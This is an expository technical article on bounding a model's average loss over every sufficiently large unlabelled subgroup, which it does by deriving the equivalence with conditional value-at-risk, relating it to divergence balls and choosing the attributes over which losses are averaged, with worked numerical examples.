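# Bounding a model's loss on every large enough subgroup without group labels

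## What a guarantee for unknown subgroups promises

A worst-subgroup guarantee is an upper bound on a machine-learning model's average loss in every group that makes up at least a chosen share of the data. Whoever issues the guarantee doesn't have to name the groups, but does need to choose that minimum share and know the model's loss on each case. The bound applies to speakers of a minority dialect, people who ask about an unusual illness, and any mixture of the two, as long as the group is large enough.

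Engineers mostly train and judge models by average performance. A small group contributes little to the average, so a model can do well on average while performing badly for that group. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, give the example of speech recognisers that are accurate overall but have systematically high error rates for people with minority accents. They call this pattern representation disparity and cite reports of it in face recognition, language identification and automatic video captioning. The disparity can also grow over time, because people tend to stop using a system that serves them badly. The next round of training data then contains fewer of them, and the retrained model may do even worse for those who stay.

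Take an AI assistant that fails in 2% of its conversations. Ninety per cent of its users see a failure rate of 1%, and the other 10% see one of 11%. If all users converse equally often, the two rates combine to give the average:

$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.11 = 0.02.$$

Nothing in the company's records identifies the 10%. They may share a dialect, a profession, a habit of asking long questions, or several of these. An engineer who sees only the 2% can't tell that one user in ten fares eleven times worse than the rest.

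### Why nobody has labelled the group

If each conversation had a label, finding the 11% would take one line of arithmetic. Hashimoto and colleagues say the label is often missing because operators do not ask for sensitive demographic information or cannot tell in advance which demographics to protect.

The law bars some companies from asking for group labels. *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, part of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's equal-credit regulation, prohibits lenders from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. There are exceptions, including self-tests for discrimination, in which applicants may decline to answer. For home loans, however, lenders must request this kind of information. *Awareness in Practice* (Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed, 2019) traces the difference to the 1970s, when regulators feared that collecting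 such data would itself make discrimination easier. The paper also describes a case from 2013, when US authorities found that Ally Financial, a car-loan company, had overcharged more than 230,000 minority borrowers but had no record of exactly which customers those were. The Bureau had to guess from surnames and places of residence, and some white customers received compensation cheques by mistake. According to the paper, technology companies rarely get clear guidance on whether to collect such data, and many large ones do not collect or infer some of these attributes at all.

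European law has been similarly uncertain. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020) describes data protection rules as likely to inhibit the collection of many demographic attributes, and says it is unclear what exceptions fairness work might enjoy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since widened one such exception. Previously, only providers of high-risk AI systems could process especially sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. Now the organisations that deploy those systems, and the providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, may do so too, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary.

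Even if the law were more permissive, evaluators could not check a group that nobody has thought of. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts the right dose of Warfarin, a blood thinner. Plotting its error by age and race together revealed large differences between groups that separate plots for age and race did not show. Checking every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 59,049 groups if a group may leave some attributes unspecified, and most of those groups will contain too few people for a reliable average. The ten may also leave out the attribute that matters.

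### The vocabulary

$X$ is a case, here one conversation, and its *loss* $\ell(X)$ measures how badly the model did on it. With pass-or-fail scoring, the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, so the average loss is the failure rate.

The *reference distribution* $P$ is the distribution of cases that produced the data. The assistant's average loss is $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(X)] = 0.02$, where $\mathbb{E}_P$ is the average over $P$. A group's size is its share of $P$, which can differ a lot from its share of the world. Li and colleagues cite a count in which fewer than 5% of participants in cancer trials funded by the US National Cancer Institute were non-white. For a model built on those trials, all non-white patients together would fall below a threshold of 5%, however many there are in the country.

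A *subgroup of mass $a$* is a distribution $Q$ that makes up a share $a$ of the reference distribution:

$$P = aQ + (1-a)Q',$$

where $Q'$ is everything else. The badly served users are a subgroup of mass 0.1. The definition is broader than the everyday notion of a group, because membership may be a matter of chance. Imagine going through the conversations and keeping each one with some probability, which may depend in any way at all on the conversation and on who took part in it. Whatever one keeps is a subgroup, and its mass is the share kept. The *minimum mass* $\alpha$ is the smallest $a$ that the guarantee covers.

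The *likelihood ratio*

$$L(x) = \frac{dQ(x)}{dP(x)}$$

is how many times more probable a case $x$ is under $Q$ than under $P$. For the badly served users it equals 10 on their own conversations and 0 on everyone else's. In general a subgroup of mass $a$ can never have a likelihood ratio above $1/a$, since $aQ$ is a part of $P$ and cannot exceed the whole. The converse holds as well: if the likelihood ratio stays below $1/\alpha$ everywhere, then taking $\alpha Q$ out of $P$ leaves nothing negative behind, and $Q$ is a subgroup of mass at least $\alpha$. A floor on the size of groups and a ceiling on the likelihood ratio are therefore the same condition.

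Other conditions on the likelihood ratio are possible, and a large part of the literature uses them. One picks a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$ and averages it over the reference distribution, which gives a divergence, a measure of how far $Q$ lies from $P$. A *divergence ball* of radius $\rho$ contains every distribution for which that average is at most $\rho$:

$$\{\,Q : \mathbb{E}_P[f(L(X))] \le \rho\,\}.$$

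With the chi-square divergence, $f(t) = (t-1)^2$, the distribution of badly served users is at a distance of $0.1 \times (10-1)^2 + 0.9 \times (0-1)^2 = 9$ from the reference distribution. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that the ceiling on the likelihood ratio also defines an $f$-divergence ball, with an $f$ that is 0 up to $1/\alpha$ and infinite beyond it.

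*Distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) is training against the worst distribution in such a set. If $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\mathcal{U}$ for the set, the problem is

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; X)].$$

Ordinary average-loss training, which the papers call empirical risk minimization, is the special case in which $\mathcal{U}$ contains only the reference distribution.

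### The promise itself

The guarantee has two numbers in it, a minimum mass $\alpha$ and a loss $W$:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(X)] \le W \quad \text{for every subgroup } Q \text{ of mass at least } \alpha.$$

The *worst-subgroup loss* $W_\alpha$ is the smallest $W$ that makes the statement true. We can show without group labels that it equals the average of the worst $\alpha$ share of losses, which is called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) in finance.

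A value of $W$ means little without its $\alpha$. In the example, with $\alpha = 0.1$, no valid $W$ can be lower than 0.11, because the badly served users are themselves one of the subgroups that the promise covers. With $\alpha = 0.2$, they are too small a group to be covered on their own. Suppose that the company compares only groups of users, and that each user has a stable failure rate. The worst fifth of users then consists of the badly served tenth and an equal number of others, with a joint failure rate of 6%. The company could truthfully announce that no group of a fifth or more of its users sees failures in over 6% of conversations, even though one user in ten sees them in 11%.

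A bound on the average loss is much weaker than the subgroup guarantee, because an assistant that fails in 2% of all conversations could fail every time in a group that makes up 2% of them. A bound for listed groups can be tighter and can reach much smaller groups, but it doesn't cover any group missing from the list. Some methods greatly lengthen the list by checking every group that a structured family of rules over recorded attributes can define, but Hashimoto and colleagues doubt that anyone can easily choose attributes that capture the hidden groups. A bound for every input covers everybody, but when losses are 0 or 1, one possible failure raises the bound to 1, which makes it useless. The subgroup guarantee is a bound on the average at $\alpha = 1$ and approaches a bound on the worst case as $\alpha$ shrinks towards 0.

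The guarantee also covers some changes in who uses the system. If the badly served users grow from 10% to 50% of the traffic, their conversations become five times as probable as before and the others a little over half as probable. Both ratios are below the ceiling of 10, so $W$ also bounds the new average, which is 6%. Li and colleagues present their method mainly as a way to check how well a model will perform when the population in operation differs from the one in the data. The guarantee does not cover kinds of conversation that are absent from the reference distribution, because no finite likelihood ratio can give them positive probability.

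Both Hashimoto and colleagues and Li and colleagues justify judging a model by its worst group with John Rawls's difference principle, which holds that a just arrangement makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. They treat predictive accuracy as a good to distribute. A company might want the bound without accepting Rawls, because it expects its mix of users to change or fears one bad failure more than many small ones.

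### Where the idea came from

Researchers in operations research, the study of decisions such as stocking and scheduling, reached the general form first. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when he knows only the mean and variance of demand. In 1973 Soyster proposed guarding against the worst value each uncertain quantity could take within some set. Researchers neglected this approach, called robust optimization, for two decades. They revived it in the late 1990s but found it too cautious for many purposes, because it treats far-fetched and likely values alike. As a compromise, they guarded against the worst *distribution* instead. Early versions allowed any distribution with given moments, such as a fixed mean and variance, including many implausible ones. In 2013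 Ben-Tal and colleagues instead allowed the distributions in a neighbourhood of a reference distribution, usually the observed data, with a radius the analyst can tune. Divergence balls are neighbourhoods of this kind.

In finance, Rockafellar and Uryasev gave conditional value-at-risk its now common formula around 2000, as a way to limit a portfolio's average loss in its worst outcomes. At about the same time, Artzner and colleagues set out axioms for a sensible measure of risk. As Kuhn and colleagues explain, any measure that satisfies these axioms and a technical continuity condition is equal to a worst-case expectation over some set of distributions. Under these conditions, limiting the average of the worst losses in finance is the same problem as planning for the worst distribution in engineering.

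Machine learning researchers began to study this guarantee seriously around 2018. Duchi and Namkoong worked out the statistics of training over divergence balls, and Hashimoto and colleagues applied a chi-square ball to user groups of unknown membership and tested it on text autocompletion. By 2021 the method was familiar enough to serve as a point of comparison. *Just Train Twice* (2021) calls CVaR training a classic instance of it and notes that CVaR training bounds the loss of the worst unknown group when $\alpha$ is close to the size of the smallest one. *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) named the goal "α-sized worst-case fairness" and credited the 2018 work. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), on the software that surrounds AI agents, uses the same inequality: the average of a quantity over any event of probability at least $\alpha$ cannot exceed its CVaR.

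### What the issuer has to decide

Anyone publishing such a guarantee must first choose the unit over which losses are averaged. If the unit is a single conversation, the assistant's failed conversations form a subgroup of mass 0.02 and loss 1, although they may have nothing in common except bad luck. If the unit is a user, luck largely averages out and the bound concerns people whom the assistant repeatedly serves badly. Li and colleagues specify *attributes* $Z$, the variables by which subgroups may differ, and replace each loss with the *conditional loss* $\mathbb{E}[\ell(X) \mid Z]$, the expected loss given those attributes. For example, if $Z$ identifies the user, the conditional loss is that user's long-run failure rate.

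The issuer must also specify the minimum mass $\alpha$ and, when using a divergence ball, the function $f$ and the radius. *Just Train Twice* treats $\alpha$ as a hyperparameter, a setting that researchers adjust to get good results. The issuer of a guarantee can't adjust it this way, because $\alpha$ determines which subgroups the guarantee covers. Instead, the issuer can fix the highest acceptable loss and report the *certificate mass* $\alpha^*$, the smallest minimum mass at which the worst-subgroup loss is still acceptable. A smaller $\alpha^*$ means a more robust model.

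Both numbers refer to the reference distribution, but the issuer has only a sample from it, and nobody observes a conditional loss directly. The issuer therefore has to choose an estimator and allow a margin for its error. The issuer must also decide whether to certify a finished model or train a new one against its worst subgroup. Li and colleagues only evaluate models, partly because robust training scales badly to large ones. Duchi and Namkoong train models, and accept somewhat worse average performance to get better results on hard cases. Finally, the issuer must judge whether the people who prompted the exercise are numerous enough in the data for the bound to cover them.

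## Why the worst subgroup is the tail of the loss distribution

To find the highest average loss over all subgroups with mass at least $\alpha$, the issuer needs only the losses. The issuer sorts them from worst to best and averages the top share $\alpha$. This requires neither a list of the subgroups nor a search through them, which would be impossible because there are infinitely many. To prove that the method works, we convert the minimum mass into a cap on the likelihood ratio, then find the highest expected loss that the cap permits.

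### From a minimum mass to a cap

A floor of $\alpha$ on a subgroup's mass is the same condition as a ceiling of $1/\alpha$ on its likelihood ratio. In symbols, if $P = aQ + (1-a)Q'$ with $a \ge \alpha$, then $Q(A) \le P(A)/a \le P(A)/\alpha$ for every set $A$ of cases. Conversely, if $L \le 1/\alpha$ and $\alpha$ is below 1, the remainder

$$Q' = \frac{P - \alpha Q}{1-\alpha}$$

has no negative probabilities and adds up to 1, so $Q$ is a subgroup of mass $\alpha$.

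The cap also ensures that $\alpha L(x)$ is never above 1, so we can sample from $Q$ by keeping each conversation $x$ in the company's records with probability $\alpha L(x)$. This always keeps conversations with the maximum ratio.

### The highest loss under the cap

The expected loss under $Q$ equals $\mathbb{E}_P[L(X)\ell(X)]$, the average loss under the reference distribution after reweighting each case by its likelihood ratio. The worst-subgroup loss is thus the solution of

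$$W_\alpha = \sup_L \left\{ \mathbb{E}_P[L(X)\,\ell(X)] \;:\; 0 \le L \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha},\; \mathbb{E}_P[L(X)] = 1 \right\}.$$

The weights must average 1 across all cases, and no case can have a weight above $1/\alpha$. Moving weight from a case with loss 3 to a case with loss 7 that is still below this limit raises the weighted average loss. The average is highest when the worst cases each have weight $1/\alpha$ and the others have none. Those worst cases make up a share $\alpha$ of all cases, because $\alpha \times 1/\alpha = 1$. The maximum is therefore the average of the worst $\alpha$ share of losses, which is CVaR at level $\alpha$.

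A short inequality proves the result for any loss with a finite average and gives a formula for computing it. Write $(t)_+$ for $t$ when it is positive and 0 otherwise, and choose any number $\eta$. Since $L$ averages 1,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[L\ell] = \eta + \mathbb{E}_P[L(\ell-\eta)] \le \eta + \mathbb{E}_P[L(\ell-\eta)_+] \le \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}_P[(\ell-\eta)_+].$$

The first inequality follows from ignoring the cases where $\ell$ is below $\eta$, and the second from replacing $L$ with its cap. The right-hand side no longer contains $Q$, so every choice of $\eta$ gives a bound that holds for all subgroups of mass at least $\alpha$. A poor choice only makes the bound looser.

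Both inequalities become equalities when $L$ is $1/\alpha$ wherever the loss exceeds $\eta$ and 0 wherever it falls short. On cases where the loss equals $\eta$ exactly, $\ell - \eta$ is 0 and the weight makes no difference to the sum, so one can put there whatever is still needed for $L$ to average 1. This works when

$$P(\ell > \eta) \le \alpha \le P(\ell \ge \eta),$$

which means that $\eta$ is a $(1-\alpha)$ quantile of the losses, the point at which the worst $\alpha$ share begins. Some such point always exists, and so

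$$W_\alpha = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell) = \inf_\eta \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}_P[(\ell-\eta)_+] \right\}.$$

*Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) introduced this formula. The paper defines levels by the share outside the tail, so its 0.9 is 0.1 here. In finance, the quantile $\eta$ is called value-at-risk. Banks have used it widely, but it does not measure how large the losses beyond it are.

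Minimising over $\eta$ finds the *worst* subgroup because the minimum lies where the share of cases with losses above $\eta$ crosses $\alpha$. Raising $\eta$ by a tiny amount $\delta$ increases the first term in the formula by $\delta$ and reduces the second by $\delta\,P(\ell > \eta)/\alpha$, since the excess over $\eta$ gets smaller for every case above it. The total therefore falls as long as more than a share $\alpha$ of the cases lie above $\eta$, and rises once fewer do.

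### Ten losses, and what to do about ties

Suppose that graders score the assistant on ten equally common kinds of request, from 0 for perfect help to 10 for none, and find these losses:

$$0,\; 0,\; 1,\; 1,\; 2,\; 2,\; 3,\; 5,\; 7,\; 9.$$

The average loss is 3. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the worst subgroup consists of the last three kinds of request, each with weight $10/3$, and its loss is $(5+7+9)/3 = 7$.

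A minimum mass of 0.25 is more awkward, because a quarter of ten is two and a half. The worst subgroup then takes all the requests with losses 9 and 7 and half of those with loss 5. There is nothing improper about half a kind of request, since membership of a subgroup may depend on chance. The result is

$$\frac{0.1\times 9 + 0.1\times 7 + 0.05\times 5}{0.25} = 7.4.$$

The minimisation formula gives the same number without anybody having to decide how to split the requests:

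| $\eta$ | Average excess over $\eta$ | $\eta$ + excess / 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 7.4 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 7.8 |
| 9 | 0 | 9.0 |

Including all or none of the losses equal to the threshold can give a wrong bound. The losses of 5 or more average 7, which is too low because some subgroup of mass 0.25 has a loss of 7.4. The losses strictly above 5 average 8, which is too high because no subgroup of mass 0.25 has a loss that large. The 1999 paper avoided the problem by assuming that no single loss value has positive probability, which is never true of a finite sample. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) drops the assumption. It proves that the formula still holds and that CVaR is a weighted average of the threshold and the mean loss above it. Here the threshold has a weight of $0.05/0.25 = 0.2$, so CVaR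 is $0.2 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 8 = 7.4$.

Splitting the tied cases also keeps the bound from jumping when the issuer of a guarantee changes $\alpha$ slightly. As $\alpha$ drops from 0.21 to 0.19, the threshold rises from 5 to 7, but CVaR only rises from 7.86 to 8.05. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, which uses that name for CVaR, presents this stability as an advantage over other tail measures when many cases share the same loss. The stability also helps the issuer, who can rarely justify choosing 0.20 over 0.19.

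### Passes and failures

The assistant from earlier fails in 2% of its conversations. If each failure has a loss of 1 and each success a loss of 0, the worst tenth of conversations contains every failure, and successes fill the remaining eight percentage points. The failure rate in that tenth is $0.02/0.1 = 20\%$. In the formula, $\eta$ is 0 because well over 90% of the losses are 0, and the average excess over 0 is the overall failure rate of 2%.

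The same calculation works for any failure rate $p$. Between $\eta = 0$ and $\eta = 1$, the formula traces a straight line from $p/\alpha$ to 1, and values of $\eta$ outside that range do no better. The minimum therefore lies at one end or the other:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell) = \min\left\{1, \frac{p}{\alpha}\right\}.$$

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) state this identity in *Boosted CVaR Classification* and call it "very pessimistic" because of what it implies for training. It is also disappointing for evaluation. The 20% adds no information to the 2%, because the bound only reflects the fact that a tenth of the conversations cannot contain more failures than the whole set does. An assistant that repeatedly fails the same tenth of its users gets the same figure as one that fails equally often but at random.

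The identity no longer holds once losses can take values between 0 and 1. Zhai and colleagues imagine five classifiers that are each right in 90% of cases, with at least four of the five right in every case. A system that picks one of them at random for each case is also right 90% of the time, but its probability of error never exceeds 0.2. If the loss is that probability, the system's CVaR at 10% is 0.2. A single deterministic classifier with the same accuracy has a CVaR of 1, the maximum, because all its errors fall on the same tenth of the cases.

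### When the bound is tight

The badly served users see failures in 11% of their conversations, so 20% is a valid bound but a loose one. One can calculate where the nine extra points come from. Let $G$ be a group that makes up exactly a share $\alpha$ of the reference distribution, and let $\eta$ be the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile of the losses. Subtracting the group's average loss from the minimisation formula leaves

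$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell) - \mathbb{E}[\ell \mid G] = \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big( \mathbb{E}_P[(\ell-\eta)_+ \mathbf{1}_{\text{outside } G}] + \mathbb{E}_P[(\eta-\ell)_+ \mathbf{1}_{\text{inside } G}] \Big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for the cases named in its subscript and 0 for all others. The gap grows with every bad case outside the group and with every good case inside it. For the assistant, $\eta$ is 0, so no loss inside the group can fall below it. Outside the group, however, nine tenths of the users have a failure rate of 1%, and their failures make up 0.9% of all conversations. Dividing 0.009 by 0.1 gives 0.09, exactly the difference between 20% and 11%.

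The bound is therefore exact for a group of this size only when the group is the tail, with no case inside it below the threshold and no case outside it above. That requires losses to differ much more between groups than within them, and individual passes and failures are usually far from meeting this condition. In the example, the difference between the two groups of users accounts for less than 5% of the variance in outcomes. The rest is variation within each group, where most conversations succeed and a few fail.

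Suppose instead that each conversation's loss is the long-run failure rate of its user. The loss is then 0.11 for a tenth of the conversations and 0.01 for the others, so CVaR at 10% is 11%. The two bounds differ more if the issuer sets $\alpha$ below the size of the affected group. At 5%, the bound computed from passes and failures doubles to 40%, while the bound computed from users' failure rates stays at 11%, because the worst twentieth of the users all have that rate.

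Graded losses usually fall between these extremes. If a dialect group accounts for the requests with losses 9, 5 and 2 in the list of ten, its average is 5.33, and the bound of 7 at $\alpha = 0.3$ overshoots moderately. An issuer without labels can't calculate the overshoot for a real group because it doesn't know who is in the group. But the bound is never too low for a large enough group, so a low CVaR means that every such group has a low average loss. A high CVaR does not prove that any recognisable group is badly off. Li and colleagues note that the measure is most conservative when subgroups may differ in any respect, including the correct answer to each case, and becomes less so when the issuer restricts the attributes.

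### The cap as a divergence ball

Researchers who start from divergence balls arrive at the same place. For an order $\beta > 1$, the Rényi divergence of $Q$ from $P$ is

$$D_\beta(Q\,\|\,P) = \frac{1}{\beta-1}\log \mathbb{E}_P\big[L(X)^\beta\big].$$

As $\beta$ rises, the largest values of the likelihood ratio $L$ increasingly dominate the average. In the limit, $D_\infty(Q\,\|\,P)$ is the logarithm of the maximum of $L$. The condition $L \le 1/\alpha$ is therefore equivalent to $D_\infty(Q\,\|\,P) \le \log(1/\alpha)$. As Duchi and Namkoong point out, the subgroups of mass at least $\alpha$ form a ball of radius $\log(1/\alpha)$ in the Rényi divergence of infinite order. For $\alpha = 0.1$, the radius is about 2.3.

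The order makes no difference for a group with sharp boundaries. If $Q$ is the distribution of cases in a group of mass $a$, the ratio is $1/a$ on a share $a$ of the cases and 0 elsewhere, and the formula gives $\log(1/a)$ for every $\beta$. For a partial shift, the divergence depends on the order. When the badly served users grow from 10% to 50% of the traffic, the ratio is 5 for their conversations and $5/9$ for the rest. The divergence is then $\log 5$, about 1.61, at infinite order and about 1.02 at order 2.

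Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so a ball of finite order with the same radius contains every subgroup of mass $\alpha$, along with some distributions that violate the cap. The worst-case loss over this ball is therefore at least the CVaR. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove the same ordering in *DORO* for a chi-square ball whose radius depends on $\alpha$.

### Other balls as mixtures of tails

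All these bounds can be described using coherent risk measures. A risk measure is a rule that turns a random loss into a single number, and it is coherent if it satisfies the axioms of Artzner and colleagues. In Rockafellar and Uryasev's version for losses, a loss that is always $c$ must receive the number $c$, and a loss that is never higher than another must not receive a higher number. Multiplying a loss by a positive factor must multiply its number by the same factor. The number for the sum of two losses must not exceed the sum of their numbers.

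The highest expected loss over any fixed set of distributions passes all these tests. It passes the one about sums because, under any single distribution, the expected sum of two losses is at most the sum of their separate highest expected losses. CVaR is therefore coherent, but the quantile alone is not, because it can fail the test about sums. For example, if two assistants fail independently in 8% of cases each, the threshold for either at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 0. But at least one fails in about 15% of cases, so the threshold for their combined loss is 1. An auditor who looked only at thresholds would detect risk only when considering the two assistants together.

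CVaR has one more property that matters here: it depends only on how often each loss occurs and not on which cases bear it. Mathematicians call such a measure law-invariant. Kusuoka proved in 2001 that law-invariant coherent risk measures are all built from CVaR. They have the form

$$\rho(\ell) = \sup_{\mu \in \mathcal{M}} \int \mathrm{CVaR}_a(\ell)\, d\mu(a),$$

where each $\mu$ is a set of weights on tail sizes $a$ that add up to 1, and $\mathcal{M}$ is a collection of such $\mu$. *Quantifying the degree of risk aversion of spectral risk measures* (2024) describes this Kusuoka representation as a worst-case mixture of CVaRs. The theorem needs a continuity condition called the Fatou property, which *Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* (2021) describes as nonrestrictive.

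The growth of the badly served users from 10% to 50% of the traffic shows how the mixing works. Take users' failure rates as the losses again. The shifted distribution gives weight 5 to the worst tenth and $5/9$ to everyone else. One gets the same weights by combining $4/9$ of the worst-tenth distribution, which has weight 10 on that tenth and 0 elsewhere, with $5/9$ of the original distribution, which has weight 1 everywhere. The expected loss splits in the same proportions:

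$$\tfrac{4}{9}\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1} + \tfrac{5}{9}\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1} = \tfrac{4}{9}\times 0.11 + \tfrac{5}{9}\times 0.02 = 0.06.$$

This is the 6% that a direct calculation gives.

The worst distribution in any divergence ball is a mixture of distributions that each cover only the worst share $a$ of cases, for some $a$, and multiply their probabilities by $1/a$. Among equally probable cases, the worst distribution never gives a lower loss more weight than a higher one, because swapping the two weights would raise the expected loss and leave the divergence unchanged. Its weights therefore never increase from the worst case to the best, and any such weights can be written as a mixture of this kind. *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"* (2015) rewrites all such weights in a Kullback-Leibler ball this way, where the ball limits the average of $L \log L$ and $L$ is the factor multiplying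 each case's probability. It finds no more explicit description of the resulting set of mixtures.

Li and colleagues obtain the same class of measures by letting the subgroup's size be random instead of fixed. Duchi and Namkoong similarly interpret the worst-case loss over a divergence ball as an average, over random subgroup sizes, of the loss of the worst subgroup of at least that size, using the least favourable distribution of sizes that the ball allows. They add that it is hard to say precisely which subgroup sizes a given radius corresponds to. The plain cap avoids this difficulty because its radius is $\log(1/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the minimum subgroup mass.

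## Choosing what is averaged: single cases, users or contexts

A company that sorts single conversations can't tell whether its failures are spread evenly over all users or concentrated in a badly served tenth. It can if it looks at the worst tenth of its users instead, sorted by their long-run failure rates:

| What the company sorts (α = 0.1) | Failures spread evenly | Failures concentrated |
|---|---|---|
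| Nothing (overall average) | 2% | 2% |
| Users | 2% | 11% |
| Single conversations | 20% | 20% |

### The conditional loss

The attributes $Z$ in the conditional loss of Li and colleagues, written $\mu(Z) = \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(X) \mid Z]$ from here on, can describe any such unit. $Z$ could be a user's identity, a topic, an age, or the whole text of a message. A subgroup over $Z$ is whatever remains after one keeps each case with a probability that depends on $Z$ and on nothing else. The worst-subgroup loss over $Z$, written $W_\alpha(Z)$, is the highest average loss over all such subgroups of mass at least $\alpha$. The earlier proof still works with $\mu(Z)$ in place of $\ell(X)$, so

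$$W_\alpha(Z) = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\mu(Z)).$$

The issuer has to estimate $\mu(Z)$, but the definition alone shows how the guarantee depends on $Z$. Adding attributes to $Z$ never lowers $W_\alpha(Z)$, because any subgroup that can be defined by age alone can also be defined by age and race. If $Z$ contains no attributes, the conditional loss and the worst-subgroup loss both equal the overall average loss, whatever the minimum mass. If $Z$ is a complete record of the case, including the correct answer and the model's output, the conditional loss is the loss itself and $W_\alpha(Z)$ is the case-level tail.

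Including fewer attributes in $Z$ lowers the bound, but the bound then covers fewer groups. It holds for a large enough group if, at each value of $Z$, the group's members have the same expected loss as everyone else with that value. When $Z$ is the user's identity, any group that includes all of each member's conversations meets this condition. When $Z$ is the conversation's topic, speakers of a minority dialect meet it only if their expected loss on each topic is the same as other users'. If the assistant serves them worse, their average loss may exceed the bound.

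The issuer also has to decide whether to count users or conversations. So far all users have conversed equally often, so a tenth of the users has had a tenth of the conversations. Suppose the badly served users have partly given up on the assistant and use it a third as often as the others. They then account for only 3.6% of conversations, and a guarantee for every subgroup with at least a tenth of the conversations no longer covers them as a group. A company that wants to protect people can define the reference distribution by first drawing a user at random and then drawing one of that user's conversations, which gives every user the same weight regardless of how often they use the assistant.

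### Too many attributes, or too few

Bad luck and bad labels are the main problem when $Z$ includes everything. Suppose graders mark a random 2% of successful conversations as failures. The recorded failure rate rises from 2% to just under 4%, and the rate in the worst tenth of conversations rises from 20% to nearly 40%. The user-level figure for concentrated failures rises only from 11% to about 13%, because the graders' mistakes fall on all users alike. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, raise the same objection to requiring fairness for every possible subgroup. Critics could call any imperfect classifier unfair to the people it misclassified, even though they could define that group only after seeing the mistakes.

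Defining groups by too few attributes can hide differences between the smaller groups within them. Kearns and colleagues give an example with two attributes, race and gender, in a population where black men, black women, white men and white women each make up a quarter. A classifier gives a positive label only to black men and white women, and to all of them. Half of each race and half of each gender get the label, so checking one attribute at a time shows equal rates even though every black man gets the label and no black woman does.

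To restate the example in terms of losses, let a positive label be harmful, with a loss of 1, and let any other outcome have a loss of 0. With $Z$ as race alone, or gender alone, the conditional loss is 0.5 for everyone, so $W_\alpha(Z)$ is 0.5 for every $\alpha$. With both attributes, the conditional loss is 1 for half the population, so $W_\alpha(Z)$ is 1 for every $\alpha$ up to 0.5. An auditor would naturally plot race and gender separately first, and both plots would be flat, with no sign of the disparity that appears when the attributes are combined.

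In real data, differences between groups rarely cancel so exactly, but they can cancel enough to mislead. The right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, can differ tenfold between patients, and doctors have traditionally found it by trial and error. Li and colleagues took the best available dosing model and measured its squared error on the square root of the dose. Their plot by age and race together revealed differences that separate plots by age and by race hid. An average over all patients of one race mixes ages at which the model does badly with ages at which it does well, and an average over one age group mixes races in the same way.

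An auditor who already knew that age and race interact could plot both, but the worst-subgroup loss doesn't require that knowledge. To compare four dosing models on 4,788 patients, Li and colleagues let $Z$ contain every recorded feature, including genetic markers, medical history and other drugs. They call this choice extra conservative and justify it by saying that a dosing model should work for all patients, whatever their characteristics. When subgroups had to include at least 5% of patients, all four models deteriorated badly. The worst-subgroup loss was up to six times the average loss, and the most it could be for any non-negative loss is twenty times. Because $Z$ did not include the correct dose, a patient who needed an unusual dose for unrecorded reasons did not count as badly served for that reason alone.

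Whether to define subgroups partly by the correct answer is a separate decision that can matter a good deal. In another experiment, Li and colleagues tested neural networks that assign satellite images to 62 kinds of land use. They defined subgroups by each image's metadata, such as its location and cloud cover, and then by the metadata together with the true land use. Adding the true land use made the worst-subgroup loss much higher for every network, since some kinds of land use are much harder to recognise than others. The higher figure suits an agency that expects the mix of land uses to change, but it is needlessly pessimistic for one that expects only the places and the weather to change.

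### Hidden groups that differ only in their inputs

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, choose $Z$ to be everything the model sees. A case then consists of an input $V$ and a correct answer $Y$, and the inputs come from a mixture of two unknown components:

$$P_V = aQ_0 + (1-a)Q_1.$$

$Q_0$ is the distribution of inputs from a hidden minority, and a "covariate" is an input variable. The analyst assumes that the minority's unknown share $a$ is at least $\alpha$. Members of the minority may submit different inputs, but the analyst also assumes that a given input has the same distribution of correct answers whoever submits it. Under these assumptions, the minority's expected loss is at most the CVaR of $\mathbb{E}[\ell(X) \mid V]$.

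The same bound holds if one sorts single cases, but Duchi and colleagues show why it may then be far too high. They generate points with a horizontal coordinate $x$ between −1 and 1. The 15% of points on the left lie exactly on the curve $y = |x|$, while the 85% on the right scatter around it with noise of standard deviation 1. The model has to be a straight line through the origin, so it cannot fit both sides. Minimising the average loss fits the right side, with a slope of 1, and leaves an average absolute error of about 0.8 on the right and 1 on the left.

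For that line, the worst 15% of single points have an average error of about 1.9. Three quarters of them are on the right, where the line already fits as well as any line can and the errors are noise. When points are ranked by conditional loss instead, the worst 15% have an average conditional loss of about 1.16, and most of them are on the left. This average is much closer to the minority's true loss of 1, and an engineer can see from the ranking which side a different line would help.

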